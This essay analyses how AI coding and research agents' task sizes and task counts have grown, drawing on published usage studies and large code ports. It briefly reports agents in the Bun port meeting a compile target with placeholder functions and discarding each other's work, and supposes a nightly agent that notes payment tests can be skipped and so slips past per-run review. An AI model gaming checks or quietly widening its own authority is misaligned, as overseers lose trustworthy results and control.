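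The number of actions also depended on who made the decisions. When users made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, the agent took about eight actions per turn. When Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16. But an action can be anything from reading one file to starting a long series of tests, so twice as many actions may not mean twice as much work.

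## What requests sorted by difficulty show

AI companies also have language models read users' requests and estimate how hard the work is. Unlike running time, these estimates don't change when the agent gets faster or waits for tests. But they depend on how well a model can judge the size of a job from text.

### Simple and complex messages

Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* describes a study by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar of developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. By the end, the average user was sending 44% more messages a week. Low-complexity messages had risen 22% and high-complexity messages 68%. Developers first used better models for more work of the same difficulty, and began asking for more complex work after four to six weeks. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study.

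Melas-Kyriazi doesn't explain how the researchers sorted the messages, or whether there was a class between low and high. If every message was either simple or complex, the three growth rates determine the share s that was simple at the start:

$$1.22\,s + 1.68\,(1-s) = 1.44 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.52$$

In that case, simple messages went from 52% of the total to 44%, and complex ones made up 74% of the increase. But the growth rates also fit a mix with many messages of medium difficulty. If 30% of messages were simple at the start, 30% complex and 40% medium, then medium messages grew by about 42%, and complex ones made up only 46% of the increase.

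Either way, the shift between classes can have added only a limited amount of work. If messages within each class stayed the same size on average, and no class grew faster than the complex one, total work per user grew by at most 68%. The 44% rise in messages then accounts for at least 70% of that growth, measured in logarithms. So the study looks more like evidence of growth in the number of tasks than its title suggests. The main reason for doubt is that the complex class has no upper limit. Requests for a two-hour job and a forty-hour job might both count as complex, in which case tasks could have grown a lot without leaving the class.

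More messages don't necessarily mean more tasks, either. Baumann and colleagues found that developers often have to correct the agent, so one fix can take several messages.

Melas-Kyriazi suggests that growth in complex messages came late because developers had to discover what the new models could do and firms had to reorganise their work. But the late growth could also be a quick response to a newer model. The models Melas-Kyriazi singles out, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out in late 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and the last six weeks of the study began between mid-January and mid-February, depending on when in March the data end. Without a control group, we can't separate the two explanations.

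Work on documentation grew most (62%), followed by architecture (52%), code review (51%) and learning (50%), while work on the appearance of user interfaces grew only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi's explanation is that more AI-written code leaves more to document, understand and review. If that's right, large tasks create demand for small ones. After an agent rewrites the booking program, someone at the firm has to find out how the new payment code works, get the manual updated and have the changes reviewed, each of which may take one or more messages.

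### Larger code changes

Cursor also publishes an index of how much developers build with its tools. Since the first week of January 2026, when the index starts, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled and the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Sarkar's earlier comparison of companies found that pull requests stayed about the same size after Cursor's agent became the default, so the growth in size may have come later.

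AI edits tripled, but the amount of work probably grew by less, because some of the edits replace code that developers used to type. If AI's share of a developer's code rises from 25% to 75% and the total amount of code stays the same, AI edits triple.

DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports a smaller increase in pull requests, from a median of 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026 at the same group of companies. DX attributes the increase to AI writing more lines than people do for the same job. We can estimate how much this could explain. If AI writes a share a of all lines, and uses w lines where a person would use one, then the average number of lines for a fixed amount of work is:

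$$\frac{1}{a/w + (1-a)}$$

DX puts AI's share at about 50%, so "nearly doubled" implies that it started at around 26%. If AI code is twice as long as a person's for the same work, that rise in share would make the average pull request 16% longer. However much longer AI code were, the increase could not exceed 48%, which is less than the 64% that DX measured. This check is rough because it uses averages while DX reports a median, and AI code may have become wordier over the year. But it suggests that developers are also putting more work into each pull request.

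A pull request can still take many instructions. Cursor looked at agents that run on its own servers and found that about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request, compared with over four fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns. Reviewers merged 67% of the pull requests from single-turn conversations and 59% of those from the longer ones, so about 22% of the single-turn conversations and at least 47% of the longer ones ended in a merged change. A system that rates each message separately could label a dozen messages simple even though together they produced one large change.

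Averages per user also don't show how much users differ. The most active 10% of Cursor's users account for nearly two thirds of its tokens. If messages are equally concentrated, these users could have produced the whole 44% rise in the study of 500 companies by sending 66% more messages, even if the other 90% sent no more than before. In the most active group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

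### The largest request of the month

The steepest growth in task size comes from OpenAI's study of its coding agent, Codex. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each of a selection of requests. The requests came from a random 0.1% of users with personal accounts who let OpenAI train on their data. The table shows the share of users who made at least one request above each threshold in a month, and how much requests per user would have to grow to explain the change if the sizes of requests stayed the same:

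| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 | Growth in requests that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | × 2.8 |
| Over eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | × 14 |

The last column is needed because one large request is enough for a user to count. Someone who rolls a die once has a 17% chance of a six, and someone who rolls it ten times has an 84% chance of at least one, with the same die. Similarly, if a user makes n requests in a month and each has an independent chance q of exceeding the threshold, the chance P that at least one does is:

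$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With q fixed, the number of requests has to grow by the following factor to raise P from its December value to its May value:

$$\frac{n_{\text{May}}}{n_{\text{Dec}}} = \frac{\ln(1 - P_{\text{May}})}{\ln(1 - P_{\text{Dec}})}$$

For the eight-hour threshold, this is ln 0.744 divided by ln 0.979, or about 14. So a user who made 14 times as many requests, none of them larger than before, would be as likely to cross that threshold as the May figure implies.

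Johnston and colleagues don't report the number of requests per user, which would settle the question, but we can compare the shares of users who passed the one-hour and eight-hour thresholds. If requests had grown 14-fold with no change in size, 99.8% of users would have made a request of over an hour in May, but only 70% did. If requests had grown 2.8-fold with no change in size, only 5.7% of users would have made one of over eight hours, but 26% did. No single growth rate fits both thresholds. By this formula, about 5% of the requests that took over an hour also took over eight in December, and about 24% did in May, regardless of how many requests people made in total.

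The formula assumes that all users make about the same number of requests, which is unrealistic. When use is very unequal, the share of users who cross the one-hour threshold rises slowly even if requests multiply, because many people still make hardly any. If requests per user follow a gamma distribution (a skewed curve) in which the busiest tenth of users make nearly 60% of all requests, growth in the number of requests alone could explain both rows of the table, but requests per user would have to grow about 25-fold in five months.

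This seems far too fast. Among the heaviest 1% of individual users, daily running time rose by about 50% during the period that Johnston and colleagues observed. If that period began on 7 April, as it did for their figures on OpenAI staff, running time would grow only about 2.6-fold in five months at the same pace. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than 50-fold between November and June, but partly because researchers switched from chat to agents and used more compute for each task.

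The largest requests probably got larger, if the model's estimates are sound. But the twelvefold rise in the share of users who made a request that took over eight hours exaggerates the change, because people almost certainly made more requests too. If requests per user grew 2.8-fold, for example, the chance that any given request took over eight hours rose about fivefold.

The people in the sample also changed. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers with personal accounts grew 137-fold from August 2025 to early June. A developer with an existing program may ask for a one-hour fix, while a newcomer without one may ask for a whole app that would take a professional several days. Such newcomers would raise the share of users with eight-hour requests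 even if nobody who used Codex in December had started delegating larger tasks. Comparing the same accounts in both months would show whether those earlier users had done so.

These figures don't measure how the typical request changed. A user who sent fifty small requests a month and now adds one ten-hour job counts fully towards the increase. Johnston and colleagues found that users are more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of work in the opening turn of a conversation as in the fourth, which suggests that people hand over the main job first and then ask for smaller refinements. A user's largest request can therefore grow while most turns stay short, as they did in the running-time logs.

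### How the model estimated hours

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, made the estimates. It was instructed to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI, ignoring waiting, approvals and the AI's own running time. Fifty unrelated bug reports pasted into one message should therefore count as one very large request, not fifty small ones.

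To test the model, Johnston and colleagues had it rate 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The first figure means that a straight line fitted to the estimates accounts for about 42% of the variation in solving times. The estimates can therefore separate easy problems from hard ones on average, but not reliably for any single problem.

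The test also provides little evidence about the eight-hour threshold. Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, and the site's contests usually last only two or three hours. The time needed to reorganise a company's software is harder to estimate from a request, because most of the relevant information is in the software.

Rare errors matter more at a high threshold. If a typical user had 50 requests rated in December, the 2.1% of users with a request rated above eight hours would correspond to about one request in 2,400. The model could have produced all of these ratings by occasionally mistaking a long message for a long job. A constant error rate wouldn't explain the rise in the share unless requests per user also grew about 14-fold, but an error rate that grew as prompts got longer could explain some of it.

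Jobs done by newer agents may also have looked larger to the model if it saw the agent's work as well as the request. OpenAI says the model had access to Codex transcripts, and newer agents may run more tests and write longer explanations for the same job. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

### Parallel agents and reusable instructions

Users can also get more work done by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues report that in the week before 11 June 2026, 63.9% of Codex users with personal accounts and 67.4% of those in outside organisations never had two agents working at the same time. Among OpenAI's own staff, 10.7% never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at once.

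OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use AI, so an extra hour of agent work costs an employee almost nothing. Its staff are the closest thing in these data to buyers facing a very low price, and they do run more agents side by side. But they also know the models unusually well, get training in how to use them and work in an organisation that encourages it, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from price. Peak use over a week has the same weakness as the largest request, since people who start more turns are more likely to have two overlap by chance.

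Agent running times vary widely among OpenAI employees. On 11 June, the median employee who used Codex had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running nonstop, and it had risen 88% since 7 April. Each total is the sum of a person's turns, so 71 hours could be three day-long jobs or about 140 half-hour ones. The totals also include pauses of up to 30 minutes, so some of the growth may be time spent waiting.

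The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill, a set of saved instructions for a particular kind of work, also rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. When users don't have to rewrite instructions, each handoff takes less effort, which in the handoff model favours more tasks over larger ones. But some of the skills counted here are built-in features such as image generation, which may save little or no writing.

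### The estimated value of a session

In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model estimate their size in money instead of hours, based on freelance prices. The average value rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It rose about 43% for sessions that built something new, 34% for those that operated software, and 32% for those that fixed something broken.

The overall average rose less than any of these three, so some other kinds of work must have grown less in value, or sessions must have shifted towards lower-value work. Fixing broken code did fall from 33% to 19% of sessions, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The 27% may therefore understate how much more a typical coding session now covers.

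A freelancer's price depends on the hourly rate as well as the hours, so a session could also become more valuable because the work needs a rarer skill. Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to read as dollar amounts and uses them mainly to compare sessions over time.

Even if all of the 27% came from longer tasks, it would be small compared with the improvement in models. The length of task that models can finish doubled every 3.6 to seven months, so it grew about 1.8- to 3.2-fold in six months. If the failure rate in the handoff model falls by the same factors from its starting value, the best task size grows by about 40% to 95%. Many sessions probably can't grow that much, however reliable the agent gets, because the user only needs a small thing done, such as fixing a one-hour bug.

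The study also leaves out sessions that a script starts without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. If users automate their small routine jobs, the average size of the remaining sessions could rise even though no job has grown.

Anthropic also had a model list the decisions in each session and judge who made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So a typical user sets the goal and leaves most of the method to the agent. These figures are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether people have handed over more of the planning as tasks have grown.

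A few sessions involve far more delegated work than the rest. A prompt leads to about ten actions on average, but about 2% of sessions average over 100 actions per prompt, one in 270 averages over 200, and one in 2,300 averages over 500. If ten is an arithmetic mean and the top 2% of sessions have as many prompts as the others, they account for at least a fifth of the agent's actions.

Task size also seems to depend on what the user knows. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, novices at the task at least partly succeeded 77% of the time, compared with about 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher. If the risk of failure is constant over a task, the more knowledgeable users have about a third of the novices' failure rate. In the handoff model, cutting the failure rate to a third raises the best task size from 3.6 hours to 6.7. Two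 firms paying the same price for the same agent could therefore sensibly choose tasks of quite different sizes if their users differ in expertise.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, the agent has less reason to correct the user, so the user may look more expert.

### Simpler tasks among consumers

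Tasks moved in the opposite direction in Claude's consumer chat product. In its March Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from November 2025 with conversations from a week in February 2026. Average pay in the jobs where people normally do these tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, and the estimated time a person would need without AI fell by about two minutes.

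Anthropic attributes the decline partly to new, more casual users and partly to coding work moving elsewhere. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, with more questions about topics like sports results and the weather. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November and 19% in February, so people were also using the product for a wider range of tasks.

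The growth in small tasks fits the handoff model, because handing one off takes little time and often no extra money. A user can type a question and read the answer in seconds, and pays nothing more if they already have access to the product.

Newer users seem to ask for simpler things. People who had signed up a year earlier wrote more sophisticated prompts and used Claude for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. But people who found Claude useless had already left, so the remaining long-term users may have been different from the start.

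Users also gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February than in November, even though the tasks had become smaller. Autonomy can rise as tasks shrink because a user might accept whatever birthday present Claude suggests but direct every step of a month-long project.

Meanwhile, coding work was moving to Anthropic's API, which software uses to send requests to the company's models. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API requests, and the Economic Index labels each one as a separate task. A switch from ten small jobs in the chat product to one large job in Claude Code could therefore look like growth in the number of tasks, as it could in OpenRouter's records of single requests.

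### One blog post, thirteen rounds or one

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index avoids some of this confusion by sorting conversations by their main output, such as a report, a script or a translation. A model rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in the chat product and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The average difference was 0.37 points.

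About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code for different kinds of output. The other two thirds came from users delegating more on the same tasks. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median conversation that produced one in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt.

Suppose a writer needs four blog posts a month, each of which would take a person three hours. With 13 rounds per post, the writer gives 52 instructions that each cover about 14 minutes of human work, compared with four instructions that each cover three hours if one prompt per post is enough. If we count every instruction as a task, going from 13 rounds to one makes tasks 13 times larger and cuts their number by the same factor, but the demand for work hasn't changed because the writer still gets four posts.

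In any measure based on messages or turns, an increase in average size may mean that buyers want more work, or that they have stopped dividing the same work into small steps. To tell the difference, we have to look at total work as well as average size. In the Cursor study, the number of complex messages and the total number of messages both grew, so a switch to fewer, larger instructions can't be the whole explanation.

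The difference between the products might come from their users rather than the products themselves. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding tool is probably comfortable with automation and may have prepared detailed instructions. Scripts may also have started some sessions with a single prompt. The choice of model explains only part of the difference. Claude Code sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, 54% of the time, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But among conversations that used the cheaper Sonnet, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy.

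In chat and Cowork, more valuable work tends to involve more instructions as well as more output. Anthropic divided work conversations into three groups by the wage of the occupation that normally does the task. Conversations in the top group used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the bottom group. They had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Together, these two factors account for almost all of the difference in tokens (1.53 × 1.34 = 2.05), and the extra turns contribute about 59% of it on a log scale. People with larger tasks kept giving instructions as the work went on instead of handing over everything at the start.

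### How far to trust the labels

Random mistakes in sorting requests usually make growth in size look smaller than it is, because each class then contains requests that belong in the other. If the Cursor study had used only two classes, and its classifier had put a random 20% of the messages in each class into the wrong one, the reported growth of 22% for simple messages and 68% for complex ones would mean true growth of about 8% and 85%.

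But mistakes that change over time could explain the gap. Suppose the true mix of simple and complex messages never changed, but developers began writing longer prompts for the same jobs. If the classifier mistook no simple messages for complex ones in July, mistaking about 15% of them by March would be enough to produce the whole gap. Prompts on OpenRouter did get much longer during 2025, so such a change is plausible. Researchers could test for it by having people rate a random sample of requests from both dates without telling them the dates.

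A model that consistently overestimates hours does less harm to comparisons over time. If it doubles every estimate, the average still grows at the correct rate, although an eight-hour threshold is really a four-hour one. The reported trends are therefore more trustworthy than the reported hours or dollars. This is also a reason not to combine trends from different companies, since each uses its own model, categories and unit of work.

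The companies also have an interest in the results, because they all sell the use of AI. In material for finance chiefs, Cursor says that workers sent 44% more messages after the major model improvements of late 2025. Melas-Kyriazi describes the 44% as growth over the whole study, which began in July, months before those models came out, so the rise that Cursor credits to better models may have begun without them. Cursor also reports in that material that median revenue growth was 16.5% at companies with the highest token use and 5.1% at those with the lowest. This doesn't show that using more tokens raises revenue, because fast-growing companies may simply have more money and more work for AI.

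Still, the companies have published results that don't help their sales. Anthropic reported that consumer tasks had become slightly less valuable, and OpenAI published its classifier's instructions along with the imperfect correlations from its test. I put more weight on these studies than on Cursor's, mainly because readers can see more of how they were done.

Outsiders can't rerun any of the studies because the conversations are private, but they could apply OpenAI's published instructions to the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. They could then count the requests in each size band for developers who appear in both early and late months. This would measure growth in both the number and size of the same people's requests, although only for open-source developers who agreed to share their work.

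## Large projects made of many small tasks

Logs of messages and sessions rarely record which small tasks belong to the same project. But people who ran large projects have described how they divided the work, and their reports show that one purchase can cover thousands of hours of human work even if each agent handles only a small piece. Such a project can count as one huge task or thousands of small ones, depending on the level at which we count.

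### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that made Bun crash, while keeping its behaviour the same. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude agents did this for about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

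Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude saved the conclusions in a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, Sumner had the agents translate all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for bugs in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out pieces of a job, ran up to 64 agents at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took about two days. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, one component at a time, and then failing tests.

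Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. Dividing those hours by different units gives very different task sizes:

| Unit | Number | Average human time for each |
|---|---|---|
| The whole port | 1 | 6,000 hours |
| Workflow | About 50 | 120 hours |
| Commit | 6,502 | 55 minutes |

The average commit is about the size of one of the booking firm's bug fixes, but commits vary widely in size. Three commits in one hour added about 250,000 lines, while 695 commits in another hour added 44,000. Counting each agent run as a task would inflate the number of tasks, because four agents worked on each piece.

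The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices, or $27.50 per hour of human-equivalent work. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. Even at twelve hours a day, that would be 132 hours, about 2% of the time the engineers would have needed.

Dividing the work into small pieces caused problems that nobody could have found by checking each piece separately. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that set aside or discarded each other's work. Later, when Sumner asked for all the components to compile, agents met the target by replacing difficult functions with placeholders that compiled, instead of doing the work. Both times, Sumner changed the instructions for the whole workflow rather than repairing individual files.

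The port had a clear end point. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, had to pass on all six supported platforms. When they did, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the code. The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed.

### GitHub's port in larger pieces

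GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, partly so that other programs could embed it. Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub drove the work, which produced over 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't practical before agents.

Toub's team replaced one component at a time instead of rewriting everything and then switching over. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that each component had its own pull request and that the team shipped 135 releases along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks. These pull requests were small only relative to the whole project, averaging about 6,250 lines each, compared with the median of 72 lines that DX found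 across companies.

The port cost about $120,000 in tokens and took three weeks of Toub's time. If a week is 40 hours, Toub spent an average of 56 minutes on each pull request, far too little to read thousands of lines carefully. Teammates also reviewed the work and automated tests checked it, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

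In both ports, the agents could use the existing program as a specification, and the amount of old code limited the amount of work. But tests may not cover everything that users rely on, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in a live service. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but Anthropic then had to show that it behaved like the old one. It used the old version as a reference, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences. Writing the first version therefore led to many smaller tasks that nobody could have listed at the start.

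### Searching DNA and proving theorems

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, about 950 agents analysed over 200,000 sequences. The search took 21 hours. If the agents shared the sequences evenly and worked the whole time, each agent handled about 210 sequences, at about six minutes per sequence.

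Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. That direction could still have been more specific than "find something new". The more the scientists narrowed the search beforehand, the less of the project they delegated.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed the repeats and human researchers then confirmed the find in the laboratory. The search ended after 21 hours, but more research was needed because nobody yet knew what the system did.

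A search also tolerates failure much better than a port does. Suppose each of 950 agents has an independent 0.3% chance of spotting something important. The chance that at least one does is:

$$1 - 0.997^{950} \approx 94\%$$

Suppose a port has 950 pieces, each with a 0.3% chance of containing a serious error. The chance that none has a serious error is 0.997 to the power of 950, about 6%. This is why Sumner needed to test the whole program as well as have two reviewers check each piece, whereas the biologists could concentrate on checking the most promising finds.

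In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 ambitious mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the results fell into 372 groups. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. So OpenAI mostly didn't divide the problems into smaller tasks for separate agents, and the solution to one problem rarely depended on the solution to another.

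Most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives this as an average). If unsuccessful attempts took equally long, the whole run used about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each group of results. Computing time is a poor measure of how large these tasks would be for people, because mathematicians had failed for years to solve many of the problems.

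Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that the checking varied from result to result. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal, computer-checkable proof may contain errors, so readers have to look for those errors themselves. The run could end when the model had tried every problem on the list, whether or not it had solved them.

### Small repairs in bulk

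Uber uses agents for large numbers of much smaller jobs. Its programmers put new features behind flags, which are settings that turn a feature on or off. Once a feature is permanent, its flag and the code for the "off" case are no longer needed. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes AutoClean, a system that has removed more than 16,000 old flags and over a million lines of code, or about 63 lines per flag.

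AutoClean combines AI agents with an older tool that edits code by fixed rules. It repairs changes that fail the automatic tests, and a separate system called CodeCourt validates the result before the team that owns the code reviews it. Even at five minutes per flag, these reviews would take about 1,330 hours, most of a person's working year, but Uber spreads them across many teams.

Removing old flags from code is a clear case of growth in the number of tasks rather than their size. Removing one flag is rarely worth a programmer's afternoon, so flags pile up until removal takes less effort. The work also has no natural end, because programmers keep adding flags that will go out of date.

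Microsoft has figures for a more varied stream of jobs. In the ten months after GitHub's coding agent came out in May 2025, the agent opened 878 pull requests in the main code of .NET, Microsoft's software platform, and the maintainers merged 535 of them. That is about 88 pull requests a month, with 61% merged. When one failed, the maintainers lost the time they had spent reviewing it, but the other pull requests could still go ahead.

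### How products join small tasks together

In the ports, people designed the loops that handed out work. Agent products increasingly include such loops as standard features:

| Feature | What starts the next piece of work | What ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | The main agent | The main agent has the results it needs |
| Orchestrator | A new item in a backlog | Nothing, if items keep arriving |
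| Scheduled run | The clock | Someone cancels the schedule |
| Goal command | A check that finds the goal unmet | The goal is met or the budget runs out |

A subagent gets one part of a job, works on it with its own conversation history, and returns a result. R&D World reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's research product, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist subagents and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. The user gives one instruction and may never see the smaller tasks. Cursor found that 81% of its heaviest users used subagents on 29 June 2026, compared with 15% of those in the middle group.

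An orchestrator takes items from a list, such as customers' bug reports, and assigns agents to them. *Symphony*, a specification from OpenAI, connects agents to a project board and gives every issue its own agent workspace. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a manager agent that starts when an issue arrives, assigns the work, checks the output, retries failures and calls a person when it can't resolve something. Nobody needs to write a new instruction for each issue, so handing off work takes much less effort. The guide warns of "false parallelism", in which agents work on overlapping parts and produce conflicting changes. Such set-ups are still unusual, and in a given week most Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once.

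Agents working on the same project also need some shared memory, which can be very simple. In the Bun port, it included the translation guide and a table listing how long each piece of data should stay in memory, which agents could read before editing a file. Shared memory lets one small task build on another, but it can also spread mistakes. If an agent had written a wrong rule in the guide, dozens of others could have followed it.

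Scheduled runs start an agent at set times, using Claude Code's schedule command or Codex's Automations, for example. Goal commands keep an agent working until it meets a condition. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* recommends conditions that software can test, such as a web page responding in under a second, and advises against vague ones like improving the user experience. Even with a measurable condition, the work can continue indefinitely if the agent has to maintain the result as well as reach it. An agent told to keep the page's response time under a second has to return whenever someone slows the page down.

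Some companies already use agents for ongoing work of this kind. Spotify has an agent called Honk that makes the same change across thousands of code repositories. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) presents it as a way to handle maintenance that never stops. After the Bun port, Sumner's team set up a program that tests Bun's parsers day and night with automatically generated inputs. It sends any bugs to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. By July this had led to only about 15 pull requests, a tiny amount of work compared with the port. But the bug search has no end date, unlike the port, which ended when Sumner merged it.

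### A nightly job with no end date

Suppose the firm with the booking program tells an agent to fix new errors every night. The job could work like this:

1. At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts a fresh session, and the agent reads the error log and a notes file from earlier nights.
2. The agent finds two new errors and gives each to a subagent.
3. Each subagent writes a fix that would have taken a programmer an hour, and runs the tests.
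4. The agent opens two pull requests, adds what it learned to the notes file and stops after 20 minutes.
5. A programmer looks at the pull requests in the morning, and the scheduler starts again the next night.

Nothing about any single run looks ambitious. At the firm's price of $10 per hour of human-equivalent work, a night costs $20. But the instruction stays in force, so the answer to how much work the firm has delegated depends on the unit:

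| Unit | Number after one year | Number after two years | Human time for each, after one year | Human time for each, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 730 | 1,460 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Nightly run | 365 | 730 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Instruction | 1 | 1 | 730 hours | 1,460 hours |

In the second year, the firm has twice as many runs of the same size, but they still come from one instruction, so the work can be counted either as twice as many tasks or as one task that is twice as large. Both counts are correct, and the total is 1,460 hours either way. Counting runs is better for predicting how many reviews the firm needs, while counting by instruction shows how much work now follows from one human decision.

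The job can also create some of its own work. Suppose every fix introduces an average of r new errors, which the agent finds on later nights. If customers run into E errors from other causes, the total number of fixes is:

$$E(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{E}{1-r}, \qquad r < 1$$

If each fix introduces an average of 0.2 new errors (r = 0.2), 100 outside errors lead to 125 fixes. The run log would show a busier agent, but 25 of those fixes would correct errors caused by the agent's own repairs. If r reached 1, the agent would never run out of errors to fix, even if the rest of the program stopped changing.

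### Where to check the limits

The firm might reasonably limit each run to an hour, $50 and 200 changed lines. Every run could respect those limits while the job as a whole did something that nobody at the firm had agreed to:

| | Limit per run | Possible total in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1 hour | 365 hours |
| Spending | $50 | $18,250 |
| Changed lines | 200 | 73,000 |

At 200 lines a night, the agent could gradually rewrite a large part of the booking program without making a large change. It can also gradually gain authority through its notes file. Suppose the agent writes one night that the payment tests are unreliable and can be skipped. On every later run, it reads the note and skips them, so a one-time decision becomes a permanent rule. A reviewer who sees only that night's two fixes would have little reason to notice.

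The firm therefore has to check the limits against everything that has followed from each instruction, including the work of subagents and later runs. Limits on each run are still useful because they restrict how much can go wrong before anyone looks, but they can't replace a limit on the total. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* recommends writing down the goal, scope, permissions, stopping condition and budget before every agent run. For a scheduled job, the same list has to cover the whole schedule.

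Anthropic set a limit at this higher level in an experiment on designing binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude ran many design and screening steps by itself, but in one version of the experiment, a session had at most 12,500 hours of chip time over 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That limit was generous, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop, but it applied to the whole session, so dividing the work into more steps wouldn't have given Claude more computing.

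The firm could let the instruction for the nightly job expire after 30 nights or $600, whichever comes first. A programmer would then compare the program with the version from a month earlier, read the notes file and decide whether to renew. At two hours of work a night, each renewal would authorise a task of about 60 hours with a definite end. If renewal were automatic, or the programmer approved it without looking, the job would in practice be as open-ended as before.

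## Which kind of growth removes a task's limits

When the firm with the booking program buys fifty hours of agent work, it can limit the result, time, resources and authority, and set a stopping point, whether it asks for fifty one-hour fixes or one fifty-hour rewrite. But these limits take a different form in each case:

| Limit | Fifty fixes | One rewrite | What would remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
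| Result | Fifty faults gone | A new program that does what the old one did | The agent decides what is worth making |
| Time | One hour each | Fifty hours | The deadline renews automatically |
| Resources | $10 each | $500 | The agent can raise its own budget |
| Authority | A few files each | The whole program and everything connected to it | The agent decides which actions the job needs |
| Stopping point | A failing test passes | The new program passes the old one's tests | The agent decides when the work is good enough, or the instruction never expires |

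Each fix has a definite result, such as a refund that now comes out right, but nobody has specified what the fifty fixes should achieve together. They could all pass their tests and still leave the program with three different ways of calculating a refund. The rewrite can have an equally exact result, as the Bun port did, but someone has to spend time defining it. At twelve minutes per handoff, the firm spends ten hours on the fifty fixes. If it spends the same twelve minutes on the rewrite, each hour of the agent's work gets about 14 seconds of human attention, and the agent has to decide everything else.

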